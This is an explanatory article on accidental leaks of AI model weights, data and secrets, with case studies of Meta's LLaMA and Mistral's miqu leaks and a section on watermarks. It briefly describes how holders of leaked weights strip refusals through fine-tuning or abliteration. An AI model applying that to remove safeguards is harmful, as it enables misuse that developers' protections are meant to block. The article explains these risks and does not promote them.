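# Accidental exposure of AI model weights and training data

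## What is accidental exposure of model weights or training data?

Accidental exposure happens when an AI developer's material reaches people the developer did not intend to have it, through a mistake or a recipient's breach of terms rather than a break-in. The material may be a trained model, the data or code used to produce it, or the passwords and keys that protect them. The usual cause is a mistake in routine work, such as setting permissions, packaging a release, handling credentials or reviewing an alert.

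*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports at least one such leak, and perhaps two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the strongest models of the time. The two models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts that went unnoticed or that companies kept secret would not appear in that record.

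### What each kind of material gives its holder

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A large model has billions of them, each setting the strength of one connection in a neural network. A computer uses them to calculate the model's answer to a user's input. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run and modify the model without going through its developer.

This makes them unusually valuable to an outsider. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains finished weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network before training. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An outsider may be able to infer the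 architecture from the structure of the weights.

Someone who holds the weights can also get around the developer's safeguards. The developer can't monitor how a downloaded copy is used or ban accounts, as it can with a closed model. The holder can retrain the model on new examples (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing harmful requests, or remove the refusals with a technique called abliteration. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so with frontier models the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

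Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. It gives a rival much less of a shortcut than model weights do, because the rival must still pay for the training. Developers also scrape or buy much of it, so others can often get similar data. The harm from exposed data tends to depend on whose data it is. Exposing a folder of public photographs matters little, but exposing customers' conversations or employees' messages matters a good deal to the people in them. Private files like these may be exposed even if they aren't training data, because they are stored in the same account.

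Source code is the human-readable instructions that make up a program. An AI company's code can reveal how it trains its models and makes them cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats such techniques as an asset separate from the weights. It reports that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. A leak could therefore save a competitor years of work. Techniques are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. An employee can give one away in a conference talk without copying a file.

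A secret is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. Its value depends on what access it gives. Some secrets only let the holder read files, while others let the holder change or delete them, which can do more damage.

### How exposure differs from theft, open release and imitation

Theft is deliberate, but it can overlap with accidental exposure because thieves look for other people's mistakes. RAND lists 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights, including incorrect configuration, extra copies in less secure places, and exposed credentials. All three begin with a lapse by the defender. If an engineer publishes a key by mistake and a criminal uses it to copy a model, the incident is both an accidental exposure and a theft.

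An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has deliberately published for anyone to download. In a gated release, the developer gives copies only to approved applicants or customers. Leaked weights work the same way as published ones, but a developer that plans to publish can prepare for the risks. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harm, and release it to progressively larger groups. OpenAI, for example, reported testing adversarially fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models. A developer that expects to keep a model on its own servers may have relied instead on monitoring and account bans, neither of which works on leaked copies. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could carry the risks of open weights without any of the mitigations, and the same reasoning applies to weights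 that leak by accident.

Outsiders can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can stop the flow of answers by closing an account, but a developer cannot cut off access to leaked weights this way.

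### Four routes to accidental exposure

An approved recipient may redistribute a file even though the developer's terms forbid it, and those terms are often the only barrier. Each new recipient adds more computers and staff through which the file can leak. This happened in 2023 with Meta's LLaMA, when weights that Meta was giving only to approved applicants appeared as a public download, and in 2024 with Mistral's "miqu", when an employee of a customer with early access put a copy online.

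Accidental exposure can happen when someone sets a permission too broadly. A researcher who means to share one folder may share the whole storage account, or an administrator may leave a private store open to the public. Such mistakes are hard to notice from the inside because the intended users can still open the files they need. Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of private data through an overly broad sharing link, as the company and the people who found the exposure disclosed in 2023. The same sort of error still happens. Cybernews's *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a publicly accessible storage container at 302.ai, a company that resells access to many chatbots, that held 22.72 terabytes of user data.

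A developer may set the permissions on a public release correctly but include extra files or the wrong ones. For example, a packaging script might copy a whole directory when the engineer wanted only three files from it, or an employee might upload an internal version of a model under the public version's name.

A developer may also release the file it planned to publish, but before anyone has done the safety test, legal review or sign-off that its own rules require. This counts as accidental exposure because following those rules would have delayed or prevented the release. The harm depends on what the skipped check would have found.

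### Signed links

Cloud storage is normally private, and a user must log in or present a key to read a file. A signed link is a web address that contains its own proof of permission, so anyone who has the address can use it. Signed links suit research teams, which often need to share very large files with people who have no account with them.

The owner chooses which files the link opens, what a visitor may do with them, and when the link expires. Software uses those choices and the storage account's secret key to compute a signature, then writes the choices and the signature into the address. When somebody opens the link, the storage service recomputes the signature and compares it with the one in the address. If a visitor has edited the expiry date, the signatures no longer match. But the service does not check who the visitor is, so if somebody forwards the link or posts it publicly, it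 works for everyone who finds it.

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a Shared Access Signature (SAS) token in a web address determines which data the address opens, what its holder can do with that data, and for how long. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* (2023), by the security company Wiz, describes the most common type, the account-level token. Its creator can make it cover anything from one file to an entire account and grant anything from reading to full control. The token has no maximum lifetime, and at its widest settings it is nearly equivalent to the account key.

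Such a token is also hard to track. The user's browser creates the signature, so Azure keeps no record of the token's creation, and the account still looks private to an administrator who inspects it. Cancelling one token means changing the key that signed it, which disables every other token signed with that key. Azure offers a more controlled type, the user delegation token, which is tied to an identified user and lasts at most seven days.

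### How large the files are

The size of a model file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each weight takes up. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. A model with 65 billion parameters (another word for its weights, near enough) therefore takes up

65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 billion bytes, or 130 gigabytes (GB).

The file is 130 gigabytes, or 1,040 gigabits at eight bits per byte. Downloading it at 1 gigabit per second takes 1,040 seconds, a little over 17 minutes.

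Quantisation makes the file smaller by storing each weight at lower numerical precision. Going from 16 bits to four reduces the number of values that can be distinguished from 65,536 to 16. A common method divides the weights into small blocks, stores one scaling factor for each block, and rounds every weight to a whole-number multiple of that factor. If the factor is 0.05, a weight of 0.12 becomes 2 × 0.05, or 0.10. Rounding makes the weights slightly inaccurate, which reduces the model's quality somewhat, and nobody can recover the original values from the rounded ones.

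For a model with 70 billion parameters the saving looks like this:

| Storage per weight | File size | Download at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 140 GB | about 19 minutes |
| 5 bits | about 44 GB | about 6 minutes |
| 4 bits | 35 GB | under 5 minutes |

Real files are somewhat larger because they also store the scaling factors. One 16-bit factor for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 4-bit file to about 39 GB. That fits in the combined memory of two 24 GB gaming graphics cards, while the 16-bit version needs data-centre hardware. Quantisation makes a leaked model easier to pass on and lets more people run it.

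According to RAND, the growth of frontier models, which already take up terabytes, helps defenders because larger files make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This helps only if somebody limits or watches the traffic. At 1 gigabit a second, a terabyte can be copied in about two and a quarter hours, and Microsoft's 38 terabytes would have taken about three and a half days.

### What an owner can take back

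Once weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. It can ask Hugging Face or GitHub to remove a copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep running it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make people who hold copies install a fix, whereas a company that runs a closed model can correct a flaw for all its users at once. Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release.

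A leaked secret, such as an access token, is different because its owner can revoke it, which makes every copy useless. In the Microsoft case, the company invalidated the token two days after Wiz reported it. Revoking a secret does not retrieve files that somebody downloaded while it was valid, or reverse changes that they made. Exposed private data and source code are as hard to recall as exposed weights, although a technique in the code loses value once competitors have discovered it for themselves.

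Quick detection helps much more with leaked secrets than with leaked weights. An owner who notices a leaked key before anyone uses it may avoid harm entirely, but can't get a model back once a stranger has downloaded it.

### What would make an exposure catastrophic

Most accidental exposures cost a company money, embarrass it, or compromise its users' privacy. Here, an exposure is catastrophic if it gives others the means to cause mass harm or lets them tamper with systems that many people rely on, even if no one ever does either.

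Leaked weights might be a means of mass harm if the model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. How much danger such a leak adds depends on what people can already download. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk, and in early 2026 they estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Leaking a model weaker than the open-weight ones adds little danger, but leaking the strongest closed model would immediately give people capabilities that no open-weight model has, and they could then remove its safeguards.

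Tampering can cause harm even when the model itself is not dangerous. Microsoft's link let visitors overwrite files as well as read them, and some of those files were models in a format that can run hidden code on the computer that opens them. According to Wiz, an attacker could have used this to infect anyone who downloaded the models from Microsoft's page. The amount of data exposed is a poor guide to this danger. The exposure of 22.72 terabytes at 302.ai was a serious breach of privacy but, based on what Cybernews reported, not catastrophic. A leaked key only a few dozen characters long could be catastrophic if it let a stranger alter software that millions of people install.

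## How did Meta's LLaMA weights become public?

Meta announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) on 24 February 2023, and about a week later anyone could download its weights. Most likely, a researcher whom Meta had approved put the files on a file-sharing network or passed them to someone who did. No public evidence suggests that anyone broke into Meta's systems.

### From announcement to leak

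LLaMA was a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it wanted researchers without much computing power to be able to study such models. It licensed the weights for noncommercial research to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and said it would decide on access case by case. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories could apply.

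The models were attractive because they performed well for their size. According to Meta, the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on many tests. It could run on a single data-centre chip that cost a few dollars an hour to rent. At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models on their own servers, so outsiders who wanted to run or modify a model this good had few alternatives.

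Applicants filled in a Google form. Meta's instructions, which survive in a copy of its *LLaMA* code repository, tell successful applicants to expect an email with a signed link and to paste that link into a short download program. The program inserts each file's name into the link in turn and downloads that file. One link therefore gave access to all four models, even if the applicant needed only the smallest. The program has no login step, so Meta's terms were the only barrier to a recipient forwarding the link or the files.

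On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the poster's username as "llamanon" and dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, but CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* date it to Friday.

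Somebody then advertised the torrent on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA by opening a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files. Anyone can open one, and visitors can see it while the project's owners decide whether to accept it. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at Meta's application form. A second pull request offered another set of weights.

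The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared them with the version Meta distributed and that they matched.

### What Shawn Presser did

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, says he did not leak LLaMA, but he made it much easier to get. His download page, *llama-dl* (2023), and a transcript of his interview with The Verge give his account of what happened.

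Presser started downloading the torrent, grew impatient, and looked through the files that had already arrived. He found Meta's download program, which contained the leaker's link. The link still worked, and downloading the weights directly from Meta was much faster than using the torrent. Presser announced this on Twitter and put a script on GitHub so that other people could use the link too.

The four models have about 118 billion weights in total, or 236 GB at two bytes each. Presser's download was 235 GB and took 98 minutes. He estimated that the torrent would have taken about six hours. He gave more dramatic speeds in the interview, perhaps because he was remembering a different computer, but the sequence of events is the same in both accounts.

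Meta shut off the link within a couple of hours. In an earlier version of the page, Presser recorded the closure at 2:43 a.m. US Central time. By 3:58 a.m. he had copied the weights to a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare and pointed his script there. Most storage companies charge for each gigabyte downloaded, so giving away such large files usually costs thousands of dollars, but Cloudflare's service charged nothing for downloads. Presser assumed that thousands of people used his copy, though he had no count.

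His reasons were that he thought individuals should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers, and that the torrent already made the weights available to anyone determined to get them. He conceded that sharing models like this might become dangerous within the next ten years, but he didn't think it was dangerous yet. He recalled that people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 dangerous in 2019, and that everyone then lost interest in it.

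### What is known about the leaker

The best evidence about the leaker is the link Presser found. It came from Meta's approval process, which suggests that the leak began with an approved applicant. Presser thought so too, and doubted that a Meta employee was responsible. He expected that Meta could identify the applicant by checking the link against its records. But the applicant might have shared the link, or lost it to someone else, before the weights reached 4chan. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source, and it doesn't appear to have named anyone since.

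Analytics India Magazine instead reported that Meta had put a unique identifier in the leaked model itself to catch leakers. This is probably a garbled account of the personal link. Di Ferrante found that the leaked and official versions matched, which would be surprising if Meta had marked each recipient's copy differently.

Other claims have less evidence. 80 Level, a site for video game developers, reported that the leaker had also opened the pull request on GitHub. That is possible, but anyone who had seen the 4chan post could have opened it. Some people online suspected Meta of arranging the leak for publicity, but no public evidence supports this.

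### How Meta responded

Meta did not deny the leak or apologise for it. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and reports the spokesperson's view that the current strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. "Circumvent" describes the people who downloaded the torrent better than the leaker, who had apparently gone through the process or knew someone who had. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

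Meta also sent takedown requests. Hugging Face staff posted a notice that Meta had called one user's copy "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties" and a possible copyright infringement. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice (2023) against Presser's page. The contractor claimed that most of the other users' copies of the page also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Presser's page held a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves, so removing it did not affect the torrent.

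In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), who led the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They said the full model had "regrettably, but predictably" appeared on BitTorrent within days. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had assessed the risk of a leak beforehand, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model only on Meta's own servers. They complained that Meta's research paper and documentation seemed not to consider the ethics of a public release at all.

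The senators asked for answers by 15 June. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. No written reply from Meta appears to be public, so the number of LLaMA recipients is still unknown.

### Was the leak a lapse or a predictable result?

Blumenthal and Hawley thought Meta should have seen the leak coming. A simple calculation helps to test that. Suppose a developer gives copies to *n* recipients, each of whom has a probability *p* of leaking, independently of the others. One recipient keeps the files private with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

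1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1,000 recipients each independently have a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The numbers here and in the table below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often approved researchers leak models.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
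|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To keep the overall risk of a leak below 5% with 1,000 recipients, a developer would need each recipient to have less than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaking the weights. An application form probably couldn't establish that about anyone. Sharing the weights with a much smaller group reduces the risk a lot but doesn't eliminate it. Mistral's "miqu" leaked in 2024 through an employee of one early-access customer.

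The risk can be higher than the formula suggests because recipients differ. If 999 of the 1,000 recipients would never leak and one certainly will, the average probability is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak is 100%. Vetting could remove all the risk in that case if the developer could identify that one recipient. Recipients' choices also may not be independent, which can make the risk lower than the formula gives for the same average probability. For example, if the model disappoints everyone, nobody may bother to leak it.

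The probability of a leak depends on the model as well as on who receives it, so Meta's experience with earlier models may have been misleading. The company told Vice that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models. One of those, OPT-175B, was also available only on request and doesn't seem to have leaked. But it was far too large for most hobbyists to run, whereas many people wanted LLaMA and could find a machine to run at least the smaller versions.

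It is unclear how many people received LLaMA. In *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama*, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access by July but didn't say how many it granted. Many of the requests may have come after the leak made the model famous. Meta had invited applications from researchers around the world, so it probably meant to approve more than a few.

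Meta did make mistakes with the link. It left the leaker's link working after the torrent had made it public, and seems to have closed it only once Presser drew attention to it. It also let a single link give access to every model. For the next version, Llama 2, Meta warned in its download instructions that links would expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. These limits would have stopped Presser from downloading the weights directly from Meta, or at least made it less likely. They wouldn't have prevented the original leak, because the leaker needed to download the files only once.

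The leak was therefore mainly a predictable result of Meta's decision to hand out copies, and the lapse with the link made it spread faster. Meta could have prevented this kind of leak by keeping the weights on its own servers, but researchers would then have had less freedom to examine and modify the model, and that freedom was much of the reason for releasing it. Meta could reasonably have accepted a high chance of a leak if it thought the harm would be small, but it published little to show that it had considered the question.

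### Did the predicted harm happen?

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each new one in circulation made it more likely that somebody would discover a dangerous ability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up with the worst of both worlds, because most of the public still had no real access to LLaMA but any malicious person who went looking could get it.

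Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, were sceptical of predictions of a wave of malicious use. They wrote that people had been making such predictions for some time, yet there didn't seem to be any documented cases. They excluded students cheating, error-filled AI journalism and similar uses on the grounds that these aren't meant to cause harm. The Verge pointed out that LLaMA was a raw model that took technical skill to set up, and that Meta had not trained it for conversation, unlike ChatGPT.

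Some misuse followed. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, described 4chan users altering the model and posting screenshots of its antisemitic output. Another 4chan user, the software engineer Alfredo Ortega, turned the 13-billion-parameter version into a chatbot called BasedGPT, which people prompted to produce hate speech. But Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*. If so, the leak was not to blame for BasedGPT, which is evidence about the danger of giving out weights at all.

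Blumenthal and Hawley also noted that people had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They added that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This shows that the model could help a fraudster, but the senators cited no case of anyone using it for fraud. They wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting it.

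None of these accounts documents the wave of spam and phishing that Ladish expected. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because the accounts all date from the first few months and people can't tell from a spam email which model wrote it. The senators also noted that people had misused ChatGPT, a closed model, for phishing and malware, so anyone who wrote phishing emails with LLaMA might have used another model if LLaMA had not been available.

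### What the leak made possible

The benefits are better documented, but few of them clearly depended on the leak. One that did was Presser's work on the settings that control how LLaMA chooses each word. Early users had found the model's writing poor, and Presser found that Meta's default settings were part of the cause. For instance, they did nothing to discourage repetition, so the model tended to repeat itself. Presser changed the settings, got much better results, and published the fix on 7 March. An approved researcher could have done the same, but Presser was using the leaked weights.

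Alpaca, which Stanford University researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions, is a weaker example of the leak's influence. Meta had invited researchers like them to apply for access, and they withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. This suggests that they had obtained LLaMA with permission and would have built Alpaca without the leak. The leak probably mattered more to people who wanted to repeat Stanford's work but were unlikely to get Meta's approval.

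The program llama.cpp let people run LLaMA on ordinary computers, partly by using quantised weights. Justine Tunney (2023), a programmer who worked on it, thought it attracted so much attention because it made large language models easier to run. With 4-bit weights, the roughly 30-billion-parameter model took up 20 GB and ran comfortably on a PC with 32 GB of memory. It isn't clear how whoever first wrote the program got the weights, so it might have been written without the leak. But llama.cpp doesn't include any weights, so each user has to find a copy. The leak therefore gave it many more potential users than Meta's application process would have.

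On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 openly, to businesses as well as researchers. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, had warned after the leak that betraying a company's trust would make it harder for people to release models. Meta instead became more open, although Fortune pointed out that the new licence restricted use by Meta's largest rivals. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

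Meta may well have released Llama 2 openly even without the leak. A week before the leak, it had called LLaMA part of its "commitment to open science". Meta gave reasons other than the leak for the open release, saying that outside developers would find and fix problems faster and citing the demand for the first LLaMA and its own decade of open research. Zuckerberg said that open source drives innovation because more developers can build with new technology. The leak at most made an existing preference easier to act on, by showing that the application process could not keep the weights from people Meta had not approved and by giving the company several months to watch what happened when anyone could download a strong model.

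## How did an early Mistral model leak through a customer?

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face that turned out to belong to the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. As with LLaMA, the leak came from a recipient rather than from the developer's own computers. But Mensch said Mistral had made the model for only "a few selected customers", and that the leaked copy was watermarked.

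### The upload

Around 28 January, an account called miqudev uploaded a model named "miqu-1-70b". According to VentureBeat, an anonymous user, possibly miqudev, posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The model's original page, *miqu 70b*, was 491 bytes long. On it, miqudev called the model the "first model in the potential series" and explained how to run it, but didn't say who had trained it.

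The upload consisted of three quantised versions of the same model, which store most weights in roughly two, four and five bits respectively. The file list for miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* gives their sizes as 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. Nobody appears to have published the 16-bit version, which would have taken up about 138 GB.

### How users linked it to Mistral

The best clue on the page was the line "Prompt format: Mistral". A prompt format is the set of markers that indicate where the user's message begins and ends, and a model works best with the format used in its training. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Neither clue proved much, since anyone could have chosen the name or trained a model on Mistral's format.

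In *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, the Hugging Face user Nexesenex noted that one of miqu's settings, which affects how a model keeps track of word positions, was 1,000,000 rather than the 10,000 usual in models based on Meta's Llama 2. Miqu could also handle about 32,000 tokens of text at once, eight times as many as Llama 2. Meta said that its programming model CodeLlama 70B had the same unusual setting, but Nexesenex's tests suggested that it used 10,000. CodeLlama 70B also came out a few days after miqu and did much worse on general tests. All this made it unlikely that miqu was an ordinary fine-tuned version of a model that Meta had published.

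Other users compared miqu's answers with those of Mistral Medium, a stronger model that Mistral sold access to without publishing its weights. Dataconomy (2024) reproduces a 30 January post by the user Teortaxes, who was "100% convinced" that the two were the same. Teortaxes thought a prankster might have trained a model to solve the same well-known puzzles, but not to phrase its answers identically in Russian too.

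However, a prankster could have trained another model on Mistral Medium's answers, and that model might have picked up Mistral Medium's phrasing in several languages. The newsletter AI News described miqu as a possible "leak or distillation" of Mistral Medium, with neither proven. Two versions of a company's model can also be hard to tell apart from their answers alone. In one comparison of two Llama models in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a statistical classifier identified the right one only 57% to 69% of the time, depending on which text features it used, compared with 50% for guessing.

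### What Mensch confirmed

Mensch confirmed on X on 31 January that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, to start working with customers quickly. The main stage of training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in autumn 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

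Researchers at Stanford University later confirmed that miqu derived from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes the test they used, which checks whether two models began training from the same random numbers. Each layer of a neural network contains many units, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. Units in the same position usually match if one model derives from the other, but the pairs come out in a random order if the models started from different random numbers. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models.

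AI News announced that miqu was "confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint", meaning a saved copy from partway through development. The two models' similar answers fit that description, but Mensch's statement did not identify the leaked model as Mistral Medium or establish how closely the two were related.

Mensch's statement is also the only public evidence that a customer's employee was responsible. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that some people had suspected that Mistral itself leaked the model, because the company had recently released its Mixtral model through a torrent. Mistral had an interest in denying this, but no public evidence contradicts Mensch's account. He named neither the customer nor the employee, and he didn't say whether the employee was miqudev.

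### Why a customer had the weights

A company that sells an AI model usually keeps the weights and lets customers send the model questions over the internet. Mensch explained why Mistral had made the model in a hurry, but not why it gave customers the weight files. A likely reason is that some businesses don't want to send sensitive data to another company. A bank, for example, might want to run the model on its own servers so that its customers' records stay there.

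Mistral's terms for these customers are not public. Mensch's word "leaked" implies that the employee had no permission to publish the model, but it isn't clear what the customer had promised about storing the model or limiting access to it. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which seems to conflict with "a few selected customers". He may have meant that Mistral imposed few restrictions on the customers it chose, or that the model's existence was not secret.

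Sharing a model with only a few customers reduces the risk of a leak less than it seems to, because the risk depends on how many people can copy the files, as in the many-recipients calculation for LLaMA. If five customers each gave 40 employees access to the files, Mistral would be relying on 200 people not to leak them, most of whom it had never met.

### Turning the quantised files back into 16-bit weights

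Miqudev's files suited people who only wanted to run the model, because they were in the format used by llama.cpp, the program that had made LLaMA easy to run at home. But most fine-tuning software expects 16-bit weights in a different format, so other users converted the largest file. The best-known conversion was *miqu-1-70b-sf*, by a user called 152334H. Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a page from a company that runs models for customers, dates the conversion to 30 January, two days after the leak.

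The conversion restores the 16-bit format but doesn't undo the rounding. If the scaling factor is 0.05, a program that reads a stored 2 writes 0.10 as a 16-bit number. The original weight could have been 0.12, 0.09 or 0.10, since all three would have been stored as 2. The new file is almost three times as large as the 5-bit one but contains no more information about the original model.

152334H gave the converted model and the 5-bit file the same prompt, which requested florid prose about a "cute catgirl", and found that the results "roughly (but not entirely)" matched. Both opened with the same words but diverged partway through the first sentence. Tiny differences in the arithmetic can change which word a model produces, and each word then affects the ones after it.

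Nobody outside Mistral and its customers can measure how much the original rounding reduced the model's quality, because that would require the 16-bit weights. But the leaked files show how the loss grows at lower precision. Nexesenex measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word, so lower is better. Miqudev's 2-bit file scored 4.31, while a 3-bit version that Nexesenex made from the 5-bit file scored 3.84. A new 2-bit version that Nexesenex made from the 5-bit file with a better rounding method scored 4.22.

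People built on the model despite the lost precision. By April 2025, Hugging Face listed 25 fine-tuned versions of 152334H's conversion and 50 merges, which combine the weights of two or more models or rearrange the layers of one. One merge, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, repeats some of miqu's layers to make a larger model, and was still online in August 2026. 152334H had attached a licence that banned merging without permission, but probably couldn't enforce it without owning the model.

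### What a watermark can and cannot do

A watermark is a hidden mark that a developer can detect later. To trace leaks, the developer gives each recipient a copy with a different watermark and records who received which one. The watermark might be a secret pattern of tiny changes to some of the weights. If a copy appears online, the developer compares it with the patterns on record.

The developer can instead train each copy to give a particular strange answer to a secret prompt. It can test a suspected copy by sending it the prompt, even if the weights are on someone else's server. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding such a mark to Mistral 7B barely affected its abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.69% to 59.59%. In *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025),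 researchers transferred a mark from Mistral 7B to its instruction-following version and detected it every time. Detection became somewhat less reliable after they merged the model with another.

A watermark in a model's outputs can instead show that a text came from the model, which could expose a company secretly using a leaked copy. The developer makes the model slightly favour certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern in long texts. But the software that chooses each word usually adds the pattern, so someone who has the weights can avoid it by using different software.

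Mistral has not said publicly how it marked the leaked model or whether each customer's copy had its own mark. Mensch mentioned the watermark and the customer in the same sentence, which suggests that the watermark may have led Mistral to the customer, but he didn't say so. Mistral could also have recognised the file in some other way, or the employee could have confessed.

Users on Hugging Face asked whether quantising the model had removed the watermark. Quantising rounds the weights, which can erase a mark made of very small changes. With a scaling factor of 0.05, for example, weights of 0.120 and 0.121 both become 0.10, so a mark that depended on the difference between them would disappear. A developer can prevent this by adding the mark after quantisation. One commenter claimed, without citing a source, that Mistral itself had given partners a quantised version. If so, the employee may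 have uploaded the file much as Mistral had supplied it.

Even a watermark that survives can identify only the customer whose copy leaked, not which employee leaked it or whether a thief took it from the customer. Two customers could also compare their copies, find the differences and try to remove them. Later changes to the model may also make it harder to recognise. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) compared several methods of recognising a model from its answers, without a watermark. One existing method, TRAP, scored 0.25 on the original Mistral 7B but zero on fine-tuned, pruned and merged versions, no better than on an unrelated model. The paper's own method scored 0.25 to 0.60 on the modified versions and 0.10 on the unrelated one.

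A watermark also can't stop anyone from using a leaked copy of the model, though it may discourage leaks if recipients know about it and expect to be punished.

### How Mistral responded

Mensch responded on the model's own page with a joke. VentureBeat said that he "appears" to have left a comment there suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". It was actually a pull request from an account named arthurmensch, according to its record on Hugging Face, and miqudev accepted it. Miqudev was still active on 4 February, four days after Mensch's statement on X, and accepted modster's proposal, *Add miku.mp4 to the readme*, to put a video on the page.

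Mistral does not seem to have asked Hugging Face to remove the files, whereas Meta had sent takedown requests over LLaMA. The Decoder reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to do so, and a copy of the file list from April 2025 still includes all three. One user asked for the model's removal out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open-source AI, in a report titled *Ethical issue(s)*. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. An account called safesign had a duplicate of miqudev's page, so deleting the original would still have left a copy on Hugging Face.

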